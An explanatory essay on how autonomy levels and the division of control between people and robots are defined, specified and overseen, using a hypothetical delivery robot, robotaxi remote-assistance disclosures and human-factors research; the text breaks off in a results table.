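Levels 4 and 5 look identical in the table because they differ in their operating limits, the places and conditions the makers designed the car for. A level 4 car drives itself only within such limits, such as in a mapped district or in traffic jams, while a level 5 car must drive itself wherever a person could drive. A shuttle on one fenced road and a taxi that covers most of a city can both be level 4, so the level number is incomplete unless the limits are given with it.

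The number also doesn't measure skill. A level 3 car and a level 4 car could have the same cameras and drive equally well in the same places, but differ in whether a person had to be ready to take over. Informal summaries can obscure what the person has to do. For example, a table that Sifakis reproduces from Wikipedia describes level 2 as "hands off", which readers could easily mistake for permission to stop paying attention.

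In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the J3016 standard leaves out active safety systems such as automatic emergency braking. These systems do briefly take control of a car's speed. A J3016-style level for the delivery robot would therefore not reflect its automatic brake.

### Measuring autonomy from the outside

Assessing a robot on these scales usually requires information from its maker, such as the robot's goals and who can override it. Pittman proposes, with good reason, to estimate the level from behaviour alone. A robot in use may be more or less autonomous than its designers stated, and an outsider may have no access to its design.

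An observer would record the machine's actions and compare them with a stored table of how people perform the same actions. For a turn, the table would hold the direction, speed, duration and angle. Each action becomes a symbol, so a manoeuvre becomes a string. A program then computes the edit distance between the robot's string and the human one. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Pittman treats a larger distance as a sign of greater autonomy, and maps scores from 0 to 5.9 onto levels 1 to 5 of the SAE scale.

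Suppose a person pushing a trolley passes the pallet on the left: forward, left, forward, right, forward. A robot that does the same has an edit distance of 0. A robot that passes on the right has a distance of 2, because two symbols differ. If the distance is used as the score, Pittman's table puts the first robot at level 1 and the second at level 2. But an operator with a joystick could have steered either robot along either path.

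The assumption that unhumanlike movement indicates autonomy seems doubtful in general. CANVAS, the delivery software trained on human driving, might move much as a person would and so get a low score, while a robot controlled remotely over a slow video link might jerk and hesitate and so get a high one. Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework, without testing it on data, and acknowledges several limits. The measure needs good sensors, biased or deliberately misleading input could distort its results, and it covers only actions with a recorded human equivalent. It also gives only a minimum level of autonomy, because a machine may be capable of more than an observer sees.

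Better software might fix some of this, but the robot's path still wouldn't show whether a supervisor could have stopped it and saw no reason to. At the pallet, levels 5, 6 and 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale would look the same if the supervisor approved promptly.

### Two delivery robots on three scales

The scales conflict most clearly when used to rank two machines. A hypothetical company runs two versions of its delivery robot. The campus robot follows one mapped path inside a fenced university. If anything blocks it, it stops until the path is clear, and it never contacts anyone. The street robot serves a whole district. It finds its own way round pallets and keeps a record that a supervisor can request, but it waits for a supervisor's approval before crossing a road.

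| Scale | Campus robot | Street robot | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | 10 | 8 at a pallet, 5 at a crossing | Campus robot |
| Marra and McNeil's three attributes | No operator contact, little tolerance of uncertainty, low assertiveness | Contact at crossings, more tolerance of uncertainty, more assertiveness | Neither |
| SAE J3016, by analogy | 4 | 4 | Equal |

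J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads, so its levels apply to the last row only by analogy. Both robots are level 4 because they drive themselves within their limits and can stop safely when they can't go on. But if the company relies on a supervisor to watch the video and spot cyclists, a person is doing part of the driving task, and the street robot is nearer level 2, even with the same software.

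The campus robot ranks first on the ten-level scale because no one there has any decisions to make. Oddly, the company could also move the street robot's crossings from level 5 to level 10 by removing the supervisors. The scale would then rate the robot as more autonomous, even though it would be no better at judging traffic and probably more dangerous.

### The case against levels

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Removing a robot's supervisors increases its self-directedness without changing its self-sufficiency. They call it over-trust when a machine has more freedom than ability, and under-reliance when it has more ability than freedom. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers,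 which a large team of engineers managed closely because a failure would have been so costly. A robot with plenty of both can still cause trouble if the people around it can't tell what it is doing.

Their article was a response to the Defense Science Board's 2012 report, which advised the US Defense Department to abandon the debate over levels of autonomy. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the Board's task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems. The Board's main complaint was that people had turned Sheridan's description into a development plan, treating his levels as steps of increasing difficulty and placing each vehicle on one step at a time. In practice a mission consists of many functions, some running at once. Each may be divided differently between person and computer, and that division can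 change during the mission.

The street robot supports this because, as it approaches a crossing, it is steering itself, waiting for approval and ready to brake, and those three functions have different levels of autonomy. Parasuraman and colleagues' profile partly addresses this problem by separating the stages, but a robot would need a separate profile for each task, and possibly for each moment.

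Bradshaw and colleagues also object that it isn't always clear which of two arrangements is higher, since a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at once. They add that levels encourage designers to think of a machine as a straightforward substitute for a person. When the machine takes over a task, the person's work changes and doesn't simply shrink. A householder with a robot for the chores still has to set its goals and check on it, which requires a different skill from doing the chores.

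They also object that levels give designers little guidance and aren't "human-centered". These criticisms are harder to assess. A thermometer gives a doctor little guidance about treatment, but that isn't a reason to stop using it. The stronger objection is that levels may not measure any one thing.

### What can be said for levels

The most direct defence of levels comes from Kaber, the human factors researcher whose strict definition of autonomy excluded every version of the delivery robot. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who disagree with the defence, Kaber accepts that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results and that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. But he considers the models handy and the best that human factors researchers can offer designers, so he thinks it would be unwise to discard them before there is a replacement. He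 would rather make them finer-grained, and cites SAE's adoption of a taxonomy as a sign that practitioners find levels useful.

The evidence depends on the setting. Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis to test whether the degree of automation predicts people's performance, workload and awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the results support such predictions for simple work, but object that only 4 of the 18 studies used participants who weren't students. They examined those four apart from the rest, along with their own experiment, in which licensed operators worked in a full nuclear control-room simulator.

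For routine performance they report Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. A tau near 1 in every study would mean that performance reliably improved with the level of automation. The five studies gave values of −0.816, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The negative value came from military personnel planning routes for drones, and the 1 from airline pilots in a full simulator. Their own nuclear experiment showed no effect on routine performance, though operators' awareness of the situation improved as more of the procedure was automated.

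Five studies are too few to settle much. Tau can swing widely when there are only a few levels to rank, and Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method, which they took from the meta-analysis. Their own experiment was still awaiting publication. Still, using levels to predict how people will perform in a cockpit or control room requires evidence from such places, and these results don't provide it.

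Practitioners also disagree about whether levels of automation are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation working group that found several airlines had started with rigid levels of cockpit automation and then abandoned them. Pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Kaber's example of road vehicles, for which SAE adopted a scale, supports using levels, but its adoption doesn't show that the scale improves car design.

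Levels of autonomy have been more useful as names for settings. Marra and McNeil report that operators of the Predator and Reaper drones could choose between manual flight, monitored semi-autonomous flight and pre-programmed flight. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a system for household tasks with three levels that can be adjusted to the task or the user's preference. At the lowest level, the user directs the robot's navigation and actions in detail with eye movements and brain signals. At the highest, the user only selects a food or drink, and the robot does the rest. People can use these levels without a theory of autonomy because each one specifies what the user does and what the robot does.

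Descriptions of autonomy levels are also useful in experiments. Hellström describes a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which a delivery robot either asked a person for confirmation or decided by itself whether to continue. People blamed the robot more for errors when it decided by itself. The comparison required only two clearly described settings, whether or not they matched levels 5 and 7 on a scale.

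### Describing who depends on whom

One candidate for the replacement Kaber requested is a focus on interdependence, the ways in which person and machine rely on each other during a task. In papers from 2011 and 2012, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued that designers should concentrate on it. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, good teamwork requires not only a division of duties but also that each side can observe, understand and predict what the other is doing, and that the machine responds to direction when something goes wrong. They criticise "strong silent" automation, which may do its own job well but gives people no useful signals about it.

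*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* describes Castelfranchi's definition of autonomy, which fits this approach because it treats autonomy as a relation between two agents with respect to a particular task.

A designer who worked this way might replace the street robot's level with a list like the following.

| Task | What the robot needs from people | What people need from the robot |
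|---|---|---|
| Passing a pallet | Nothing, if the gap is wide enough | Warning before it leaves the kerb, and a record of its choice |
| Crossing a road | A supervisor's approval | A clear view of the traffic, and enough time to judge it |
| A bicycle lying across the pavement | Someone to move it | A request that a passer-by can understand |

For the cyclist who swerved when the robot left the kerb, the first row is more useful than any autonomy level. It raises the question of whether anybody received a warning, which an investigator can check. It also shows a duty the maker could have given the robot but perhaps didn't.

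One drawback of this approach is that a full list for a commercial robot would be long, and two such lists are harder to compare than two numbers, which may be why people keep asking for numbers. Bradshaw and colleagues argue mainly from examples and earlier research, and they report no experiment showing that designers who analysed interdependence built safer machines than designers who used levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, who share much of their dissatisfaction, warn that focusing only on teamwork or trust could narrow a designer's thinking just as levels did. A maker could still print a level beside each row of the table, where it would at least refer to a single task.

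## How can the division of control be written down exactly?

A list of who depends on whom still leaves out the numbers. It gives a supervisor "enough time" to judge the traffic, but an engineer has to program a specific number of seconds and decide what the robot does when they run out. For each control loop, a usable specification states who senses the situation, who decides, who may override the decision, how long they have, what happens if nobody responds, and under which operating limits all of this holds.

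### A specification for the delivery robot

This table describes a hypothetical delivery robot with a remote supervisor. The numbers are invented, but a real manufacturer would need to fill in the same entries with real ones.

| Loop | Who senses | Who decides | Who may override | Time allowed | If nobody answers | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | Wheel sensor | Speed controller | Emergency brake | Too short for a person | Does not arise | Slopes up to 10% |
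| Emergency braking | Laser scanner | Brake program | Nobody | Too short for a person | Does not arise | Speeds up to 3 metres a second |
| Passing a pallet on the pavement | Robot | Robot | Supervisor, by stopping it | Until it enters the gap | It goes ahead | Dry pavement, gap of at least 70 cm |
| Leaving the kerb | Robot, and supervisor by video | Supervisor | Robot, by refusing | 60 seconds to approve | It stays on the pavement and tries another street | Daylight, side streets only |
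| Crossing a road | Robot, and supervisor by video | Supervisor approves, robot picks the moment | Robot, by refusing | 60 seconds to approve; approval lapses after 5 | It waits at the kerb | Marked crossings only |
| Stuck or damaged | Robot reports the fault | Supervisor | Field worker on the spot | 10 minutes | It stays put with its lights on, and a second supervisor gets the request | The whole service area |

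The column for silence is easy to forget, but it determines whether the supervisor can only veto an action, as at the pallet (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), or must approve it first, as at the kerb (level 5). Approval for a crossing lapses after five seconds because the traffic may have changed since the supervisor gave it.

The last column needs its own rule. If rain starts while the robot is in the gap, the third row no longer applies, and the maker has to specify what replaces it. Stopping is the obvious choice, but the robot would then block the narrow gap for the next person with a wheelchair.

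### Who can take control from whom

"May override" is less exact than it looks. If a supervisor stops the robot, can the robot start itself again a second later? Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, offer a vocabulary for such cases. They treat authority as a relation between two agents over a resource, such as the steering, and distinguish three strengths of it:

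- **Access.** The agent may use the resource, but has to wait if the other agent is using it.
- **Pre-emptability.** The agent may take the resource from the other whenever it needs to.
- **Control guarantee.** Once the agent has the resource, the other cannot take it away.

One agent gains control at the other's expense, so if the supervisor has a control guarantee over the wheels, the robot has no power to pre-empt. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010), an earlier paper from the same group, works out the possible pairings. Four of them are shown below for the delivery robot's wheels.

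| Robot has | Supervisor has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Whoever has the wheels keeps them until finished |
| Access | Pre-emptability | The supervisor can take the wheels at any moment, and the robot must wait to get them back |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can take the wheels back from the other without end |
| No access | Pre-emptability | The robot cannot use the wheels even when the supervisor isn't using them |

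Tessier and Dehais warn that giving the supervisor and the robot equal powers to pre-empt each other makes a system inefficient or even dangerous. The supervisor could steer left and the robot could take the wheels back and steer right, repeatedly, until one of them stops or the robot hits something. Equal access without pre-emption avoids this conflict, but a supervisor who saw the robot heading for a cyclist would have to wait for it to finish using the wheels.

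Authority is also relative to the other party. The supervisor may be able to pre-empt the route planner but not the emergency brake. With *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a system with a planner, a brake, a supervisor and a field worker with a hand controller has six pairs. For each pair, the maker has to settle who can pre-empt whom on every resource they share. This is tedious, but it leaves fewer disputes for later. Tessier and Dehais prefer to study authority rather than autonomy because autonomy concerns only the machine. They complain that designers often treat the operator as a backup who never fails.

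### Blending two commands

In shared control, commands from the person and the robot reach the wheels at the same time, so a formula has to combine them. A common one is a weighted average:

*u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_robot*

Here *u* is the command that goes to the motors, such as a turning rate in degrees per second. *u_human* is the command from the person's joystick, *u_robot* is the command the software would give by itself, and *α* is a number from 0 to 1. At *α* = 0 the formula gives plain teleoperation, and at *α* = 1 the joystick has no effect.

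*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) uses "policy blending" as the general name for such combinations and "arbitration" for the choice of weight. Because a joystick is a crude way of expressing what a person is trying to do, the robot first predicts the person's goal and then helps. Dragan and Srinivasa's earlier conference paper, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), proposed that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction.

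A simple rule of this kind, made up here for illustration, uses the probability *c* that the software assigns to its best guess about the person's goal:

*α = α_max·(c − c₀)/(1 − c₀)* if *c > c₀*, and *α* = 0 otherwise

The designer chooses *c₀*, the confidence below which the robot gives no help, and *α_max*, the most weight the robot's command can have. In this example, *c₀* is 0.5 and *α_max* is 0.8. At the pallet, the supervisor turns the robot towards the gap at 10 degrees per second, and the software calculates that reaching the gap requires 30. If the software's confidence that the supervisor wants the gap is 90 per cent, then *α* = 0.8 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.64, and the robot turns at 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 30 = 22.8 degrees per second. If its confidence is only 55 per cent, *α* falls to 0.08 and the robot turns at 11.6 degrees per second, close to the supervisor's command.

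Dragan and Srinivasa tested how the type of arbitration, the correctness of the prediction and the difficulty of the task affected people teleoperating a robot arm. Aggressive help was more efficient when the robot had guessed correctly, but people found its mistakes much easier to handle when the help was timid. On easy tasks, their preferences split according to how much they wanted to stay in control. In the 2013 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is. Confidence in the goal is therefore not enough to set the weight, because the delivery robot may be nearly certain that the supervisor wants it to go through the gap but quite unsure whether it will fit.

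Averaging can also go badly wrong. Suppose the supervisor steers left round the pallet at 20 degrees per second, the software steers right at 20, and *α* is 0.5. The commands cancel out and the robot drives straight into the bricks, which neither command alone would have caused. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes a way to avoid this by giving the person more control wherever the robot has several options, such as two ways round an obstacle. The software represents each option with a von Mises distribution, which is roughly a bell curve wrapped round a circle of directions. One peak in the combined curve means there is one sensible direction, and more than one means the robot is at a decision point. A reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error, learns how to set the weight.

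Blending also means that a record of *u* alone does not show what the supervisor wanted, because countless combinations of joystick input, software command and weight can produce a turning rate of 22.8 degrees per second. The specification should require the robot to store all three.

### Taking turns

In traded control, *α* is always 0 or 1, and the difficulty lies instead in defining the switch between them. The maker has to specify the condition for each switch, who may trigger it, and how it is signaled to the other party.

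Tessier and Dehais describe three arrangements for who may change how autonomous the robot is. In *adjustable autonomy*, only the person can, and a slow or mistaken operator can make things worse. In *adaptive autonomy*, only the machine can. It may react faster, but the operator can't take over at will when the robot seems to be misbehaving. In *mixed initiative*, both can, but somebody still has to decide whose choice prevails when they disagree.

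A basic safety condition is that exactly one party commands the vehicle at any moment. Mercier and colleagues give examples of both ways to break this condition. If an operator seizes the joystick while a robot is following its own route, the operator and the robot are both in command. If an aircraft's autopilot disconnects itself and the crew do not notice, no one is flying the aircraft.

Their experiment shows that satisfying the condition isn't enough. Fourteen people remotely controlled a ground robot on a search mission. While each was steering by hand to identify a target, the experimenters secretly simulated a failing battery, and the robot switched itself from manual to supervised mode and started back to base. The screen signalled the change by turning the battery icon from green to orange, blinking the mode display and showing "Return to base" in green. Ten of the 14 didn't understand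 what had happened and kept trying to identify the target. Although one party was in command throughout, as the condition requires, most of the operators were wrong about which party it was.

Eye-tracking recordings may help explain why. Three of the ten looked at none of the three signs, so a bigger warning might have helped them. Two others looked at both the mode display and "Return to base" and still did not understand. All four people who did understand had looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign. Perhaps they needed to see why the switch had happened as well as that it had happened. One task with fourteen people is too little evidence to establish this, and someone who already suspects a fault is more likely to look at the battery. Still, a maker could easily display the reason.

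The robot in the experiment followed its plan without accounting for the conflict. Mercier and colleagues propose software that detects when a person's actions and the robot's plan are incompatible, looks for a new plan, and if necessary sends the operator information or changes who has authority. A simpler precaution is a handshake, in which the party giving up control keeps it until the other confirms, and the robot stops if no confirmation comes within a few seconds. The handshake would not help an operator who pressed "confirm" out of habit.

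### Robots that change their level of autonomy

Traded control is one form of variable autonomy, in which a robot's level of autonomy changes with circumstances during operation. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers on variable autonomy published from 2010 to 2021. Thirty defined it, a much higher share than the 98 in 500 for autonomy itself, but those 30 used six different names for the idea. Some authors used "adjustable" only for changes by the operator and "adaptive" only for changes by the machine, while others used the words interchangeably.

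Reinmund and colleagues sort the designs by four questions, and a maker could add the answers to the delivery robot's specification.

- **Who starts the change?** It can be the operator, the system or either of them.
- **What changes?** Control can pass entirely from one side to the other, or move between several fixed levels. A finer-grained design adjusts particular permissions, such as the area in which a drone may fly by itself and for how long.
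- **When do the designers settle it?** They can fix the changes before the journey, leave them to be decided during it, or combine the two.
- **What triggers it?** The trigger can be the task (a road crossing comes up), the operator (a wristband detects stress), the system (a sensor fails) or the surroundings (it starts to snow).

Fixing the changes in advance is particularly useful for working out responsibility later. In Assigned Responsibility, a design by Small and colleagues, the designers give each segment of a task a level of autonomy beforehand, and the robot changes level when it starts the next segment. A delivery company could divide a route into autonomous driving along the pavement and a supervisor's approval at each crossing. Everyone would then know before the journey who was supposed to be in charge at the kerb. The drawback is rigidity, because the plan can't include a segment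 for an obstacle nobody expected, such as a pallet of bricks.

The evidence about which designs work is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Of 28 experiments with human participants, 11 used students from the researchers' own universities and five used members of the research team. Half took place in virtual environments, and many of the others on indoor obstacle courses. One simulated navigation study found that mixed initiative improved performance and workload compared with leaving every switch of control to the operator, but no paper in the review compared all-or-nothing switching with intermediate levels. Nearly all participants acted as operators, so the experiments provide little evidence about cyclists or passers-by. The reviewers chose papers partly by citations and journal reputation, so these are probably among the field's better studies.

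Even a count of how often control changes hands is hard to interpret. In different papers, researchers have taken it as a sign of trust, of reliance on the robot, or of efficient teamwork. A supervisor of delivery robots who seldom takes over may trust them with good reason, or may not be watching.

### Is there time for a veto?

The specification requires approval before the robot leaves the kerb. A maker might prefer to give the supervisor only a veto, because it keeps the meals moving. A veto is worth something only if it can take effect before the harm does:

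*t_message + t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_stop ≤ t_harm*

On the left, *t_message* is the time for the video to reach the supervisor and the command to travel back. The next three terms are the times the supervisor needs to notice that something is happening, understand what it is and choose a response. *t_stop* is the time the robot takes to come to rest. On the right, *t_harm* is the time until the harm happens if nobody intervenes.

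Suppose the robot is rolling at 3 metres a second and its software plans to leave the kerb 12 metres ahead, just as a cyclist arrives there. That leaves 4 seconds. With invented but plausible values, the left-hand side is as follows.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Messages, both ways | 0.5 |
| Noticing | 1.5 |
| Understanding | 1.5 |
| Deciding | 0.5 |
| Stopping | 1.5 |
| Total | 5.5 |

Adding up the times puts the veto 1.5 seconds too late. This is slightly too strict, because the robot covers less ground while braking. If it slows by 2 metres per second every second, it takes 1.5 seconds to stop but travels only 2.25 metres, so braking could start as late as 3.25 seconds. The supervisor's command takes effect after 4 seconds, when the robot is at the kerb, so it stops 2.25 metres into the road.

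Eliminating network delay would save only half a second, and the veto would still fail. Announcing the manoeuvre two seconds earlier would give the supervisor 6 seconds, which is enough. Having the robot stop at the kerb and wait would also work, and the specification requires this. Human reaction times vary a lot, so the maker should test with slow responses rather than average ones. If a veto took 4 seconds on average and 4 were available, roughly half of all vetoes would come too late.

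### One supervisor, many robots

The calculation assumes that the supervisor is watching this robot. Companies save money when one person looks after several, and there is a standard estimate of how many that can be. *Neglect time*, *NT*, is how long a supervisor can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Autonomy* presents this as a practical measure of how autonomous a mobile robot is, since a more autonomous one can go longer without attention. *Interaction time*, *IT*, is how long the supervisor then needs to deal with it. The number of robots *N* is

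*N = NT/IT + 1*

After helping one robot, the supervisor has *NT* seconds before that robot needs help again. Helping each of the others takes *IT* seconds, so the supervisor has time for *NT/IT* of them, or *NT/IT* + 1 robots including the first. With a neglect time of 600 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, one supervisor can handle 600/30 + 1 = 21 robots.

Twenty-one robots is the maximum, because at 30 seconds each they take up all 630 seconds of the cycle. Even that works only if the robots ask for help at perfectly even intervals. In practice the intervals are uneven, and when two robots get stuck at the same time, one has to wait. Queueing theory gives the average wait if the robots ask independently and if both the time a robot works before needing help and the time the help takes vary randomly around their averages, following an exponential distribution.

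| Robots per supervisor | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 19 seconds |
| 15 | 67% | 42 seconds |
| 21 | 87% | 95 seconds |

At 21 robots, the average wait is longer than the 60 seconds the specification allows for an approval at the kerb, so many robots would stop waiting and try another street. Even at ten, the wait alone would be several times longer than the 4 seconds allowed for a veto. The specification should therefore include the number of robots per supervisor alongside the time allowed.

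The supervisor also loses track of each robot while helping the others. When they return to one, they have to work out where it is, what it was doing and why it stopped. If that takes another 30 seconds, the interaction time doubles and the estimate falls from 21 to 600/60 + 1 = 11. Hurrying through this step gets the robots moving sooner, but makes a wrong answer more likely.

Two more assumptions tend to fail in practice. Requests aren't independent if a street parade stops a dozen robots at once. Neglect time also depends on what performance counts as acceptable. If safety were the only standard, a robot that stops safely at every obstacle could go without attention all day, but customers would find that performance unacceptable.

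### What robotaxi companies disclose

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, provide the best public figures on remote assistance. On 3 February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run driverless cars or trucks. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing the next day that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. All seven companies replied, starting with Waymo and the trucking company Aurora (2026), and their letters describe which commands their remote staff may give.

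| Company | What remote staff may do | Direct control of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck asks | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes | None |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | None |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, and move the car short distances at low speed | As a last resort, up to 10 miles an hour |
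| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths round obstacles | A prompt to move a stopped car at 2 miles an hour |

Most of this is remote assistance in the strict sense, with the vehicle doing the driving. Tesla's staff can also teleoperate a car, but Tesla's letter limits this to rare cases in which everything else has failed, and requires the car to be stationary first. Waymo's prompt is meant to move a stopped car from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, at fixed steering angles. The company had never used it outside training.

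These exceptions exist because a stopped car can itself be a hazard. A vehicle usually stops when it gets no response from a human. If no one answers an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's and Nuro's cars bring themselves to a safe state if they lose the connection. This default is sound as long as the vehicle can reach a safe place without help.

Only Waymo gave figures that can be used to estimate staff per vehicle. In its letter, it reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, twice the estimate for the delivery robots. The formula would give 43 if each car ran for 21 minutes between requests and needed 30 seconds of help each time, or if it ran for 7 minutes and needed 10 seconds.

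The comparison is rough because some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment, and the 70 agents include a specialist team that deals with collisions, police and towing. Each request also goes to any free agent with the right training, rather than to one assigned to watch that car. The agent typically deals with it in seconds and returns to the pool. Pooling shortens queues because free agents can take requests while others are busy, so a pool can safely run closer to the ceiling than a lone supervisor can.

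Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the fleet drives over four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet drives about 340 miles per agent-hour. If the agents handled 30-second requests without a break, they could answer one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate could be far lower, but the published numbers aren't enough to narrow it down.

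All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that without this figure the public can't judge how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo replies that a raw count of requests would not be informative, because the car resolves the vast majority of them itself before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it does not apply to another figure Markey asked for, the proportion of sessions that changed the vehicle's driving plan.

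Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round such obstacles. But these figures are shares of all interactions, so they do not show whether the total has fallen, or by how much.

The companies were more open about message delays. Waymo's average one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas. Nuro gave a figure of 200. Motional's delay is 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 back. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 on average, but 500 at worst. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office considers this range a serious risk, citing research that found a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established how long a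 delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous.

In the veto example, messages took half a second of the 5.5 seconds, so a tenth of a second more or less is unlikely to matter much for an agent who answers questions from a stationary car. It matters more for Tesla's direct control, because a car at 10 miles an hour travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

Outdated guidance is dangerous at any speed, and the companies have planned for it. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, much as the delivery robot's specification lets an approval lapse after five seconds. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would refuse unsafe guidance, which in Tessier and Dehais' terms gives the vehicle the stronger authority over its wheels.

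A case described by Markey's office shows a limit to that assurance. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture, but offers no evidence for either. Whatever the cause of the error, the car could have rejected the advice but followed it. A vehicle can reject bad advice only if it detects the danger itself, and this one may have asked for help because it could not reliably identify what was ahead.

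## When does a person in the loop have real control?

A person in the loop has real control only if they can recognise a bad action and change the outcome. The remote assistant who helped the Waymo car past the school bus was in the loop, and so is a supervisor who approves every request from a delivery robot within a second because other robots are waiting. The delivery company could truthfully claim that a human approves each manoeuvre, even though the robots would behave the same way if a program pressed the button instead. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop can be "ornamental rather than meaningful", giving an appearance of control without affecting decisions.

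### Five conditions

A supervisor who is supposed to keep the delivery robot from rolling into a cyclist's path needs five things.

- **Information.** The supervisor can see the cyclist, preferably without relying on the software whose judgement is in doubt.
- **Time.** There are enough seconds left to pass the time test for a veto.
- **Competence.** The supervisor knows how the robot behaves at a kerb and has practised taking over.
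- **Authority.** The supervisor may refuse, and neither the robot nor the employer can overrule the refusal.
- **A working means of intervention.** The stop command reaches the wheels and stops them.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay on military AI, similarly defines meaningful involvement as a lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces. It treats passive monitoring as insufficient, but counts authority over the design before the system runs as a form of involvement. The essay proposes a model and reports no data, so evidence for these conditions has to come from elsewhere.

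All five are necessary, so a surplus of one can't make up for the absence of another. A simple model multiplies their probabilities:

*P(harm prevented) = p_information × p_time × p_competence × p_authority × p_means*

Each term is the chance that one condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. If every term is 0.9, the supervisor prevents the harm only 59 per cent of the time. If the stop button doesn't work, the last term is zero, so the chance of preventing the harm is also zero, even if the video is good.

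### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation undermines these conditions, drawing mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a plant because they regard its operators as unreliable. But they leave the operators the tasks they couldn't automate, and expect them to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

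Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target, much as a wheel loop does when *K* is too large. A skilled operator who has spent months only watching may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal.

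Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have time to do that.

Bainbridge concludes from earlier vigilance research that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a fatal accident in Detroit in 1987. An airliner's crew relied on a system that should have warned them that the wings were wrongly set for take-off. The warning failed, the crew hadn't checked the settings themselves,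 and all but one of the people aboard died.

Bainbridge argues that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen. The person can at most judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" when designers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

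This applies more to some decisions than to others. A supervisor can't recalculate the delivery robot's laser measurements, but can see from the video that the robot is about to enter a busy road. Bainbridge's article is also based on earlier research and industrial experience, not a new experiment, though later researchers tested parts of its argument.

### When the automation fails

In one of the best-known tests, published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris asked participants to make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge. They varied how much control participants kept. When the system failed, participants who had been out of the loop took longer to decide. This slowness was associated with lower situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Participants who had kept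 more control lost less situation awareness, most likely because they had been working things out for themselves and not just receiving answers.

The 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies looked for this pattern across many tasks. It ranked each study's conditions by degree of automation and by results, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Jamieson and Skraaning criticised the meta-analysis for relying mostly on students.

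| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | Better |
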